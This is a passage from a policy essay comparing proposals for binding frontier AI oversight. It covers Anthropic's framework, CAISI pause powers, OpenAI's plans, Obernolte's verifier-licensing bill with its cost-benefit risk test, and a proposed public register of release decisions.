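4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working.

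The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more covered models until it fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court for these remedies, and that the law could bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Under those limits, Commerce probably couldn't have issued the June order just because the Amazon report alarmed it. It would have had to rely on an evaluator's finding or, if it believed the danger was imminent, use a temporary measure that ended unless a court upheld it.

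This would be a real improvement on the June procedure, but the framework has no pass mark. "Significant risk" could mean one chance in ten or one in 10,000, so most of the power to decide would move from the agency to the evaluator. Anthropic also has an interest in limiting what officials can do to it. A critic could reasonably object that an agency with its own testers should be able to act on what they find.

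In November Amodei went further and suggested that new legislation could let CAISI decide when a pause in development is warranted, as Johnson reported. He prefers pauses to limits on computing power because pauses give companies a reason to build safer technology. His proposals would also require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

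CAISI would be a poor choice to hold this power without more money and firmer independence from the White House. A law could provide both, but if it also let CAISI decide for itself when a pause was "warranted", every pause would raise the same suspicions as the Fable 5 order did. The limits in Anthropic's June framework would help too, because CAISI would have to cite a listed ground for each pause.

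OpenAI has also asked for binding rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), but its plans give outsiders less power. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's own governance proposal cannot block a release, and most of what the proposal relies on, including definitions of the thresholds, doesn't exist yet. The later proposal from Altman and Brockman leaves open how anyone would enforce its limits and what governments would do.

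Obernolte's bill would instead have a new Under Secretary of Commerce license private verification organisations to assess the largest developers. Each organisation would propose its own benchmarks and methods, which the Under Secretary would have to find adequate. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be insufficiently safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That gives verifiers a strong reason to be strict, but two of them could still use different pass marks.

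The bill does define acceptable risk. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose two models each carry a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. If one brings $30 billion in benefits and the other $5 billion, only the first is acceptable, although the two are equally dangerous. An economist might defend that result, but the people who would bear the damage might not, particularly if most of the benefit went to the developer's customers. Verifiers would also have to estimate benefits, which are even harder to test than safeguards and easy for a developer to exaggerate.

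Opponents object that strict rules would protect the companies now asking for them. David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, for example by exempting firms below a certain revenue (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)). The thresholds in Anthropic's framework are consistent with his claim. But a start-up that grows past them would still face costs that its larger rivals can absorb more easily, so the cost of a review matters. If 473 trials take a tester one day each, testing one scenario requires about two years of skilled work.

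Congress may be more willing to act than it was in June. Johnson reported that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries promised in September to make AI regulation a top priority for a new Democratic majority, and that his party won the House in November. The states' record is a reason to keep expectations modest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Anthropic wants Congress to leave state laws in place unless it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures.

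A public register of release decisions would need less political agreement than any of these laws. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a developer record each important decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. The developer would later add what happened. A supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would see a summary. Only the supervisor would see the challengers' names, so junior employees could object without damaging their careers. Officials or companies could withhold secret details but would have to disclose that a decision existed.

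The government could keep the same kind of register for its own interventions, and one company could start its own without waiting for the others. Heron's entry might read: "The head of testing refused public release on 14 July. In the server exploits scenario, there was one success in 299 trials beyond the named comparison model, and none was allowed. The decision can be appealed until 24 July."
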